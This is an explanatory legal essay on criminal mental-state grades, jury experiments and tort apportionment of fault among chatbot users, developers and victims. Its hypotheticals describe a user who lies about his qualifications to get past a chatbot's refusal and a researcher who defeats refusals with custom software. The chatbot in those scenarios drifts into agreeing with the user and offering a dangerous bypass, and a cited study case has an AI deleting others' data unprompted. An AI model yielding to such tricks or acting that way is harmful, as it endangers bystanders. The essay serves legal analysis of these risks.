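Jurors have to apply these definitions, and experiments suggest they find some much harder than others. Shen and colleagues wrote 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm. Each story had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John was blameless, and only the middle sentence changed. In the main sorting test, 201 of the study's 1,326 participants each read 30 stories with the legal definitions in front of them and picked the state of mind that best fitted each one. Guessing would have given about 20% correct.

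Ginther and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then ran further experiments with 1,613 new participants. They suspected that the phrase "consciously disregards" had misled people by making recklessness sound worse than knowledge. They removed the phrase and some other complications, and asked a separate group to rate how much punishment John deserved.

| John's state of mind | Correct, Shen and colleagues | Correct, revised definitions, Ginther and colleagues | Punishment from 0 to 9, revised definitions |
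|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

In the original test, people labelled reckless stories "knowing" slightly more often than they labelled them "reckless". The new definitions helped people recognise recklessness and negligence but made them worse at recognising blameless conduct. The two studies recruited participants through different services, so the new wording may not account for the whole change.

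Participants answered more accurately when Ginther and colleagues also rewrote the stories. They were correct 70% of the time when John "realizes there is some risk", compared with 42% when he realised that harm was "very likely" but acted anyway. Even then, they did not punish knowing and reckless acts differently. Many people apparently see little moral difference between being nearly sure of hurting someone and knowingly taking a serious chance of it.

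These experiments were easier than a real trial in that the stories stated what John was thinking, which jurors usually have to infer. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) used a more realistic case, in which a driver fleeing the police at about 90 miles an hour crosses to the wrong side of a highway and kills someone. When participants could choose only between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73% chose "knowingly". When "recklessly" was also an option, 17% chose "knowingly". In a further study, people were less likely to choose "knowingly" after hearing a definition of recklessness, even though "recklessly" was not an option. Giving people the legal definitions made no detectable difference.

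The data date from 2017, but the lesson applies to any form on which a juror or company reviewer must classify a user. If "knowing misuse" is the only culpable option, many people will tick it for conduct they would otherwise call reckless.

Later work is more encouraging about knowledge of facts. In the six exploratory studies in *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), which dealt with existing facts instead of results, lay people applied the grades largely as the Code assumes. *Modeling guilty minds* had 212 participants infer what a person knew in stories about smuggling contraband, and found that they treated knowledge as different in kind from recklessness. In *Predicting the Knowledge--Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain*, Jones, Vilares and colleagues used brain scans to tell the two states apart with high accuracy, which suggests that the difference is real even when observers miss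 it.

The findings are consistent if knowledge is clearer for facts than for results. A suitcase either contains drugs or does not, whereas knowing that someone will get hurt is a matter of degree. A jury might therefore be fairly good at deciding whether Martin knew that Leila was upstairs, but bad at deciding whether he knew she would be injured or merely risked it.

The severity of the harm also affects how people judge a person's state of mind. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which the same careless act drew more blame when the harm was severe, partly because observers inferred that the person had been more negligent. People may judge Martin more careless if Leila dies than if she coughs for an hour, even though his thoughts were the same. Conversations that drifted tend to reach a court only after something terrible has happened, so this bias would probably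 count against the user.

### Do these grades belong outside the criminal courts?

Criminal courts are cautious about states of mind because they can take away a person's freedom. Freedom is not at stake when a civil court decides who pays for Leila's treatment or when a company decides whether to close Martin's account. Civil fault often depends on an objective standard, which is how a reasonable person would have behaved, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The customer did not have to show that anyone had meant to mislead him. On this view, grading Martin's state of mind adds difficulty and error to decisions that could depend on what he did.

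Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, still grades states of mind. American courts generally treat a harm as intended if the person aimed at it or was substantially certain that it would follow, which roughly combines the Code's categories of purpose and knowledge. In many states, recklessness can expose a defendant to punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. Mental state also matters when someone helps a wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism that Just Security discusses, the US Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Hilbert's article on responsibility for AI grades both developers and users by their intentions. A civil court that divides a loss by percentages can also weigh what each party knew.

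Criminal law is not wholly subjective either. Negligence under the Code depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Mott and Solomon point out that a person in Massachusetts can even be criminally reckless without noticing the danger, if an ordinary person would have realised how grave it was.

The grades can therefore be useful outside the criminal courts, but they need adjusting. Civil negligence does not require a gross deviation from reasonable care. A civil claimant also usually has to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, so Martin could be acquitted and still have to pay Leila.

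Civil juries may also find intention where a defendant only took a risk. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment by Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012) about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. When the employer had acted recklessly and thought there was only a 3% chance of injury, 35% of participants still said he had acted intentionally.

For its internal decisions, a company may only need to separate users who aimed at a harm, users who noticed a serious risk and continued, and users who should have noticed it. That would avoid the boundary between knowledge and recklessness, which people find hardest to apply. A civil court has less freedom to merge the two, because tort law already treats near-certainty of harm as intent.

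## How does tort law divide the loss between user, developer and victim?

When several people's misconduct contributes to one injury, an American civil jury usually assigns each of them a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how those percentages affect damages. State rules differ so much that, with the same verdict, an injured person can recover compensation for most of the loss in one state and nothing in another.

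Jurors could read the following hypothetical conversation in two ways. Howard's furnace keeps shutting itself off, and he complains about it to a chatbot for three weeks. The chatbot agrees that the safety switch sounds oversensitive, and eventually mentions that technicians sometimes bypass it. Howard asks how, and the chatbot declines to explain. He replies that he used to do this for a living, though he only worked one summer for a heating contractor, and the chatbot then tells him how. Howard bypasses the switch, and that night carbon monoxide fills the building.

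Some jurors will see an attack on the safeguard, because Howard inflated his qualifications to get past a refusal. Suppose they would put 80% of the fault on him and 20% on the developer. Others will see drift, because the chatbot spent three weeks blaming the switch and then brought up the bypass itself. Suppose they would reverse the figures.

### A bystander's loss

Joan lives upstairs, and the gas leaves her with injuries that cost her $1,000,000. She has done nothing wrong. She sues Howard and the developer, but Howard has no savings and no insurance that would pay.

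Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. A developer with 20% of the fault pays $200,000, and Joan bears the $800,000 that Howard can't pay. Leaving Howard out of the lawsuit would not necessarily help her. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025), for example, has jurors assign fault to everyone who contributed to the injury, including people who are absent, insolvent or unknown.

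Under joint and several liability, Joan may collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault at all. The developer pays her $1,000,000 and can then seek Howard's share from him through a claim for contribution, but the claim is worthless because Howard has no money. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) traces the retreat from this rule to the late 1980s, when many states, usually through their legislatures, began to limit what injured people could collect.

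Other states compromise by making a defendant pay for the others only if its own share of the fault is large enough. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people divide blame for harm involving AI, cite Texas, where the defendant needs a majority of the fault, and Pennsylvania, where the threshold is 60%. With a threshold of 51%, Joan's position is as follows:

| What Joan collects | Read as an attack: Howard 80%, developer 20% | Read as drift: Howard 20%, developer 80% |
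|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Full joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under full joint and several liability, Joan has no reason to care how the jury reads the log, as long as it finds some fault in the developer. The reading matters most under the threshold rule, where it changes the amount she collects by $800,000. Under that rule, raising the developer's share of the fault from 50% to 51% raises what it owes her from $500,000 to $1,000,000. If Howard were rich, she would collect $1,000,000 in all six cases, and the percentages would matter only to the two defendants.

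Some states modify several liability by dividing an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Joan has no fault, so a full reallocation would move all of Howard's share to the developer. If she had ignored a carbon monoxide alarm, her own fault would leave her with part of his share. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the injured driver had 20% of the fault and a solvent defendant had 10%, so the driver absorbed two thirds of what an insolvent defendant owed.

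### The user's own loss

Now suppose that Joan is away and the gas injures Howard, who sues the developer for his own loss of $1,000,000. His percentage of fault reduces what he can collect, and the developer is the only defendant.

The oldest rule is contributory negligence, under which a victim who bears even 1% of the fault recovers nothing. American courts took it from an English case of 1809. In *Dividing Responsibility*, Votruba (2020) found that it was still in force in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., in April 2019.

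The other states use some form of comparative fault, which reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault. In the pure form, a victim with 63% of the fault still collects 37% of the loss. Modified comparative fault adds a cut-off. A 50% bar denies recovery to a victim with half the fault or more, and a 51% bar only to a victim with more than half. Votruba counted 12 states with the pure form, 10 with a 50% bar and 23 with a 51% bar. South Dakota's test is whether the victim's negligence was slight compared with the defendant's. These numbers have since changed. Louisiana, for example, moved from the pure form to a 51% bar on 1 January 2026. English law has no such cut-off, and since 1945 judges have reduced damages by whatever share seems just.

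| What Howard collects | Read as an attack: Howard 80% | Read as drift: Howard 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 50% bar | $0 | $800,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Contributory negligence is the only one of these rules under which it makes no difference whether jurors see drift or an attack. Even those who see drift assign Howard 20% of the fault, which bars him from recovering anything. To collect in Virginia, he would have to persuade them that he was not negligent at all, not just that drifting is less blameworthy than attacking. He would then collect the full $1,000,000. The simulation in which an ideally rational user still spiraled into false beliefs would help his argument, but his exaggeration would hurt it.

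Jurors may also give a finding they don't believe to avoid a harsh result. Votruba points out that people who think a victim was slightly careless might call the victim blameless if they would otherwise have to award nothing. She adds that nobody knows how often this happens.

### Where the percentages come from

The main guidance on setting percentages comes from the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of court-made law that judges often follow but don't have to. Section 8 lists two kinds of factor. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to cause the harm. The second is how strongly that conduct is causally connected to the harm. Bublick notes that the commentary also mentions a person's individual abilities and disabilities, which could matter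 for a user who is very young or ill.

The mental states used in criminal law therefore matter here too, but as reasons to raise or lower a party's share of the fault. Howard's exaggeration suggests that he realised the bypass was risky, though his trust in the chatbot's diagnosis suggests that he didn't. The same factors apply to the developer, which was also aware of a risk if it knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Because the shares must add up to 100%, proof that Howard never worked with furnaces would probably raise his share and lower the developer's, even though the developer's conduct was the same.

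Section 8 contains no formula, and people given the same facts assign very different shares of responsibility. Votruba asked 210 American adults about Rick, who speeds along a wet, foggy road and hits a bus that has run out of gas and partly blocks the lane. The 82.5% who considered Rick negligent gave him an average share of 63%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. About 26% gave him less than half the responsibility, 16% exactly half, and 58% more than half.

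Participants preferred multiples of ten, so the difference between a 50% bar and a 51% bar matters more than it looks, because 50% is an obvious choice for an undecided juror. Part of the variation reflected how people explain behaviour in general. Jurors who look mainly to character might notice Howard's lie, while those who look mainly to circumstances might notice the three weeks of agreement before it. Real jurors deliberate and hear lawyers argue, which could narrow the spread.

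Lawyers have not settled what a percentage of fault measures. Edelman's *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (2007) shows that there are at least two methods of apportioning fault, which can lead to radically different outcomes. Appeal courts rarely correct the result. The Minnesota Supreme Court, quoted by Votruba, overturns a jury's division only if no evidence reasonably supports it or it is "manifestly and palpably" against the weight of the evidence. A figure such as 80% is therefore better understood as one jury's judgment than as a measurement.

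### Comparing malice with carelessness

Howard has meant no harm so far, but tort law treats him differently if he bypassed the switch to poison Joan. American courts traditionally refused to compare an intentional wrong with a negligent one. A careless defendant could not pay less by pointing to a criminal's greater fault, nor could the criminal by pointing to the victim's carelessness. Bublick found in 2003 that most states still refused to compare the fault of careless and intentional defendants. But courts in 22 states had recently reconsidered the rule, and 14 of those states now allowed the comparison in at least some cases.

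In *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, a Nebraska case, the amount a negligent county owed depended on whether the court could assign part of the damages to the killers. Two men raped Brandon Teena and threatened to kill Brandon. Brandon reported them to the sheriff's office, which made no effort to arrest them or provide protection, and within the week they carried out the threat. Brandon's mother sued the county. The trial court found the county negligent but assigned the killers 85% of the responsibility for $80,000 of the damages, and Brandon 1%, and ordered the county to pay $17,360.97. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed this division, holding that state law did not allow courts to apportion damages between negligent and intentional wrongdoers.

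Courts that reject the comparison often rely on the purpose of the careless defendant's duty. The Kansas Supreme Court reasons that a defendant who had a duty to guard against a crime should not pay less because the crime took place. It applied this reasoning to a restaurant whose manager failed to call the police while one customer attacked another. The comparison could also weaken incentives to prevent crime. Almost any landlord looks nearly innocent next to a murderer, so a landlord who pays only a relative share has little reason to repair the locks.

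Other courts divide the loss because they consider it unfair to make a careless party pay for a criminal, or because they read their statutes as requiring division. In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), an insurer had sent a policyholder to a doctor previously accused of sexual assault, and the doctor assaulted her. The jury put 60% of the fault on the doctor. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the argument that the insurer should bear the full loss, because the statute limited each wrongdoer to its own share. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court also held that the "fault" to be divided includes intentional wrongs. *An Answer to the Intentional Tortfeasor Question*, in Attorney at Law Magazine, reports that the majority trusted jurors to recognise how negligence can lead to an intentional wrong. The majority also saw little reason to include recklessness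 in the comparison but exclude intentional wrongs, which are often only a small step further.

The experiments on criminal fault support that last point, because people found it hard to tell knowing from reckless conduct. If liability changed sharply at that boundary, it would often depend on a distinction jurors can't draw reliably. However, the wide spread in Votruba's results is a reason to doubt the Utah court's trust in jurors' percentages.

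The Restatement allows the comparison between defendants but protects the victim with two rules. Under section 12, a person who intentionally causes an injury that cannot be split into parts is liable for all of it, whatever percentage the jury assigns. Under section 14, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share.

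Suppose Howard did poison Joan on purpose, and the jury again assigns him 80% and the developer 20%. Section 12 makes Howard liable for $1,000,000, which he doesn't have. In a state that has several liability, compares intentional and negligent fault, and has no rule like section 14, the developer pays $200,000. With section 14 it pays $1,000,000 if its negligence was failing to guard against this kind of deliberate harm. A developer could therefore owe the victim more by proving that its user was a would-be murderer than by proving that he was careless. It could still avoid paying if the court decided that it had no duty to guard Joan against such harm, or that Howard's misuse of the product or his crime relieved it of liability.

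Both special rules apply only when the user meant the harm, so they would not cover the version of Howard who lied to the chatbot but only wanted a warm apartment.

If an intentional wrongdoer can pay the damages, states also disagree about whether he can recover part of them from a careless defendant through a claim for contribution. The Restatement allows such a claim, but Illinois's contribution act does not, according to the state courts' jury instructions.

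Courts rarely allow people who intended harm to sue someone who was only careless. Bublick cites a convicted killer in Alaska who could not sue a gun manufacturer over a defect that he blamed for his prison sentence. The main exceptions involve people, such as hospital patients and prisoners, who harm themselves while someone else has a duty to keep them safe. In 2001 the Alaska Supreme Court held that a prisoner's suicide, though intentional, did not rule out a claim that the jailer had negligently failed to prevent it. A chatbot company does not have custody of its users, so a bereaved family relying on such cases would have to show that the company owed the user a comparable duty.

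### Blaming the chatbot itself

A chatbot isn't a legal person and has no money, so a juror who thinks it was at fault has to assign its share of the blame to somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues designed an experiment, published in November 2026, to find out who gets that share.

They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They taught the participants three tests for legal fault: whether someone had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over losses of $100,000:

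- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer begging for rescue from kidnappers, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband into sending money.
- A man gives a friend a chatbot's diet plan and suggests adding a weekly fast, which damages the friend's kidneys.
- An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

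In each case, the victim sues both the user and the company that built and released the system. Participants divided the fault three times. In the first phase, they could assign percentages to the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that the system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide 100% among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed.

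Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Participants did so in about 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the deleted-data records, where the developer had helped cause the harm, and in 16% or fewer of the records for the other two cases. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". People who thought the AI systems they used every day had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the system.

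When the AI system was no longer an option, much of its share went to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". They measured it in two ways. One participant's answers in the manuscript case show the difference:

| | Victim | Developer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Absolute benchmark: developer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
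| Proportional benchmark: all three shares grow at the same rate | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | |
| Participant's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

25 points leaked against the absolute benchmark (15 to the victim and 10 to the user), and about 17 leaked against the proportional benchmark. Another participant started from the same figures but moved to 12%, 47% and 41%, which is the first division rescaled. That change counts as leakage against the absolute benchmark but not the proportional one.

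Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 records, each containing one person's answers about one case. On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%). On the proportional measure, which excludes two records where participants had assigned all the fault to the AI, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

The absolute measure makes sense if a developer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% share of the fault to the employer's 45%, which took the employer over the state's 60% threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe this analogy but don't fully commit to it. The proportional figure is safer evidence that people shift blame towards users and victims, because it doesn't depend on assuming that the developer should take everything. However, every participant received the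 same instruction about the AI system, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without it. Some of the shift could therefore have come from participants reconsidering their first answers.

The experiment also does not cover deliberate attacks. All four cases involve unintentional harm, and in none does a user lie to get past a refusal or drift through weeks of conversation. Jurors might shift more blame to a user if they learned that the user had tricked the system, but the experiment did not test this.

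### Do jurors adjust the facts to reach a result?

The third phase tested whether people change their percentages once they know that a small change would shift a large amount of money. One group learned only rules without a jump in payment. Each of the other groups learned one rule with a jump: contributory negligence, a 50% bar, full joint and several liability, or joint and several liability from 51%.

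Participants crossed a threshold in only 10 of the 258 records where they had learned a rule with a jump, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the share of findings on the victim-favouring side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

None of those who crossed a threshold gave the money as their reason. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the 50% bar, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised a developer's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had assured the user that the data would be safe, which the case description did not say.

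The small effect is somewhat reassuring for Louisiana, where judges must now tell jurors about the 51% bar. But the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which may have discouraged changes. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the records began close enough to the threshold to be a good test. Evidence from real trials points to a larger effect. Best and Donohue (2012) found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely than juries in pure comparative-fault states to put more than half the fault on the victim, though other differences between the states could explain this.

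### A proposal to make the developer cover the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception to several liability. Two or more parties who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause one indivisible harm would be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect from the developer even if jurors had shifted the chatbot's share of the blame to a user who cannot pay. Nevada and Oregon already keep joint and several liability for some environmental harms, and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies it to businesses liable for the same damage.

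One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault in an innocent developer so that the victim gets paid. The experiment gives some evidence against this. Before participants learned about full joint and several liability, they assigned the developer zero fault in 58 records. After learning about it, they raised the developer's share above zero in only two of those records. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the exception could burden small companies and slow innovation, but they expect stronger incentives for safety to justify these drawbacks.

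In a state with several liability, the exception would raise Joan's recovery from $200,000 to $1,000,000 if the jury read Howard's log as an attack on the safeguard, and from $800,000 to $1,000,000 if it read the log as drift. The exception would not help Howard if he were the one injured, because he would have only one defendant to sue, and any blame that jurors shifted from the chatbot to the user would reduce his own award. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their exception can't help when blame shifts only to the victim, but in all four of their cases the user and the victim were different people. When they are the same person, any blame that shifts to the user also shifts to the victim.

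The exception covers only unintentional conduct, so it would not apply if Howard poisoned Joan on purpose. In a state that divides fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers and has no rule like section 14, Joan would then be worse off than if Howard had only been careless.

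## Does a user's circumvention excuse the developer?

Howard's developer would owe nothing, whatever share of the fault a jury might give it, if his lie to the chatbot or his tampering with the furnace relieved it of liability. A developer in this position has five arguments to try. In California, they work as follows:

| Argument | What the developer must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone used the product in a way so extraordinary that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and this counts as the sole cause of the harm | Ends the claim; lesser misuse only lowers the developer's share |
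| Modification | The same, for a change to the product | The same |
| Superseding cause | Someone else's later act was one the developer had no reason to expect, and it caused a different kind of harm | Ends the claim |
| Assumption of risk | The victim unreasonably chose to face a known danger | Lowers the award; ends the claim only if the danger is inherent in an activity such as a sport |
| Breach of terms | The user agreed to the terms of use and broke them | Does not end an injury claim by itself, but may be evidence of the user's fault |

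Some of these rules depend on a chatbot being a product, which courts have not settled. Hilbert notes that at least one decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), treated a whole chatbot as a product. Victims can also sue for negligence, where similar arguments apply.

### Misuse and modification

The leading case on careless users is the Supreme Court of California's *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly hit a freeway divider, the door of his Opel came open, and the crash threw him out and killed him. His family blamed the door latch. The defendants replied that he was drunk, had not locked the door and had not worn his seat belt. The family relied on strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Opponents of comparative fault argued that nobody can weigh a driver's carelessness against a defect in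 a latch. The court held that juries can weigh the two, and that the user's carelessness reduces the award but does not end the claim.

The court did not expect this to make manufacturers careless, partly because a manufacturer can't assume that the person injured by a defect will be at fault. That reasoning looks weaker for safeguards against circumvention, since a jury might blame anyone who tricks a chatbot. But a safeguard that fails when Howard lies may also fail for a user like Ruth, who didn't lie, so the developer still has reason to strengthen it.

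Misuse ends a claim only in extreme cases. *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires the claimant first to produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The developer then has to prove misuse. A 2013 draft of the misuse instruction from the California Courts requires conduct "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was only one of several substantial causes, the jury considers it when setting percentages of responsibility.

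In *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), a gun manufacturer argued that the plaintiff's failure to store his pistol safely was the sole cause of his injuries. The appeal court refused to end the case on that ground without a jury. The defence succeeded in *Perez v. VAS* (2010), where a worker had misused an industrial rewinding machine. According to the extract on Justia, the trial judge wrongly put the burden of proof on the worker, but the appeal court upheld the result because the evidence supported a finding that his misuse was the sole cause. He recovered nothing, and the court did not have to divide fault between the parties.

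A jury can also put most of the blame on the user and still hold the company liable. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites a Florida case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. Rane writes that the jury found this unconvincing, but the argument did reduce Tesla's share of the fault. The jury assigned about two thirds to the driver and one third to Tesla.

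The misuse instruction fits chatbots awkwardly because it covers misuse of a product "after it left" the maker's possession. A power saw leaves the factory, but ChatGPT runs on computers under OpenAI's control, and each attempt to trick it passes through those computers. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that events were beyond its control.

A model that anyone can download is more like the saw. A user can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything, and Hilbert argues that removing guardrails this way should reduce the original developer's liability and increase that of whoever removed them. In much of the United States, this argument could defeat the claim against the developer. *Product Liability and Safety*, a guide for lawyers by Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), describes both material alteration and unforeseeable misuse as complete bars to a claim when they cause the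 injury.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is less willing to excuse developers. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might have a duty to act once it learns that users are retraining the generator on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is imperfect because the court limited its rule to products that require the dangerous part, and no image generator requires that training. Sharkey's more general point that a developer's duties continue after release does not depend on the analogy.

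### Accepting the risk, breaking the rules

Assumption of risk used to be a complete defence in California product cases. In *Daly*, the Supreme Court of California objected that this rewarded manufacturers for making products so obviously defective that any user must have noticed, and it merged the defence into comparative fault. A chatbot company with notoriously unreliable safeguards therefore can't escape liability by arguing that everyone knew they were unreliable, though a court might reduce Howard's award if he knew.

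The complete defence still applies to dangers inherent in an activity, mostly in sport. A ski resort need not flatten the bumps on a run, but it must keep its towropes safe, because skiers do not accept dangers that the resort adds. A developer might argue that occasional bad advice is inherent in using a chatbot. Even if a court extended the sports rule that far, Howard could reply that the chatbot increased the danger by agreeing for three weeks that his switch was "oversensitive". The developer's argument would not apply to Joan, who never used the chatbot.

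Breach of contract is a weaker argument than it might seem. OpenAI's policies forbid users to circumvent its safeguards, and the company has relied on its terms in the Raine litigation. If Howard broke those policies, OpenAI could close his account. But the court in *Daly* explained that strict liability does not rest on consent, unlike the older law of warranty, under which a seller could protect itself with a suitable disclaimer. People can sometimes sign away a claim for ordinary negligence, but a rule against a certain use is not such a waiver, and Joan did not agree to any terms.

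The terms may still matter as evidence. If Howard read them, they help show that he knew the developer considered what he was doing dangerous. They also show that the developer expected people to try it.

European law distinguishes more sharply between the two victims. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a company liable for a defect can seek to reduce what it owes Howard if he was at fault, but it can't reduce what it owes Joan on the grounds that Howard's act contributed to her harm.

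### If the safeguard was there to stop exactly this

A superseding cause is a later event so far outside the danger a defendant created that the law no longer holds the defendant responsible. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove all four elements: that another person acted after the defendant did, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect wrongdoing, and that the act caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant should have expected.

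A developer makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to bypass a furnace's safety switch because someone might do it and poison the building's occupants. When a user circumvents the refusal and does so, the developer can hardly call the event extraordinary. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) quotes the relevant rule from section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary of court-made law. If the likelihood of a person acting in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime.

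Leaving out a safeguard would not protect a developer, even though having one can be used to prove that the developer foresaw the danger. The test includes what a developer should have expected, and a claimant could point to competitors' safeguards to show what that was. The principle prevents the developer from using Howard's lie as a complete excuse, but to prove negligence Joan still has to show that something was wrong with the safeguard or with the care the developer took.

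Anyone could think of Howard's trick in a few seconds, and Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that many users try to get past refusals. A developer would struggle to persuade a jury that it had no reason to expect such attempts.

Suppose another tenant, Nadia, is a security researcher. She spends two months writing software that finds a previously unknown input that switches off the chatbot's refusals. She gets the same instructions, uses them because she too wants a warm apartment, and poisons Joan.

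Nadia's method was unforeseeable, but that may not be enough to excuse the developer. In *Chanda v. Federal Home Loans* (2013), a California court required both the act and its results to be unforeseeable, and looked only at their "general character". Defeating a refusal and releasing carbon monoxide has the same general character whether the refusal took two months or ten seconds to defeat. *Martinez v. Vintage Petroleum* (1998) is more favourable to the developer, because it allows someone else's negligence, if sufficiently extraordinary, to excuse a defendant even if the harm was foreseeable.

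Nadia's skill probably matters more to whether the safeguard was defective at all. Under California's risk-benefit test, set out in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the developer can defend its design by proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how grave and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. If no known safeguard could have stopped Nadia without making the chatbot useless, the developer should win, no matter how predictable it was that someone would eventually break through.

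The same test is harder for the developer to pass in Howard's case, because it would have to explain why the chatbot gave him the instructions after only one unverified sentence about his work. The developer could partly answer that a stricter chatbot would also turn away real heating technicians. A jury could still conclude that the chatbot should have told everyone who asked about the switch to leave it alone and call for an inspection.

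### Suicide and crime

Courts have traditionally been more willing to excuse a defendant when the later act was suicide. In *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab* (1930), a taxi badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who later killed himself. The Washington Supreme Court rejected his widow's claim because she could not show that his injuries had caused delirium or an uncontrollable impulse. A California appeal court applied a similar rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), but was stricter with defendants who had meant to cause serious distress.

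Courts recognise an exception for special relationships, such as a jailer's with a prisoner, in addition to the one for uncontrollable impulse. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a Washington court also refused to excuse a hospital that already knew its patient was suicidal. The hospital had a duty to protect him because it knew of his condition, so it could not treat his attempt as unexpected.

The Washington Supreme Court went further in February 2026 in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, published on FindLaw. Four people aged 17 to 27 had killed themselves with a toxic chemical bought on Amazon. Their families alleged that Amazon knew buyers were using it for suicide, because bereaved parents had been contacting the company since 2018. They also alleged that the site recommended other products that would help. A lower court had held that suicide was a superseding cause, but the Supreme Court held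 that it does not automatically end such a claim. The court left for trial the question of whether the deaths were within the range of harm that Amazon should have guarded against.

The court ruled before trial, so it assumed the allegations were true, and Amazon may still argue misuse and assumption of risk. Business groups still see the ruling as a threat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Scott v. Amazon.com* (2026) records that the Chamber had urged the court to reject liability for intentional misuse that directly contradicts a manufacturer's warning.

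Parts of *Scott* apply strongly to chatbots. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) recounts the privacy group's argument that Amazon's extensive data on its customers contradicted its claim that it could not know who was vulnerable. A chatbot company may have the user's own statement that they want to die. If that user then says a question about suicide is for a novel, the reasoning in *Hunt* suggests that the lie would not excuse the company. Crisis safeguards are meant to protect suicidal people, including those looking for a way around refusals.

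But the families in *Scott* also alleged that the chemical had no legitimate household use at that purity. Chatbots have many legitimate uses, so a developer's knowledge that some users are suicidal matters less to whether it should withdraw the product than to how the chatbot should respond to someone who has shown signs of danger.

Similarly, California courts once treated a crime against another person as a superseding cause by its nature, but now ask whether it was foreseeable. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), the court warned against excusing a defendant merely because ordinary people don't commit serious crimes. Under that test, nobody would ever be liable for failing to guard against a serious crime.

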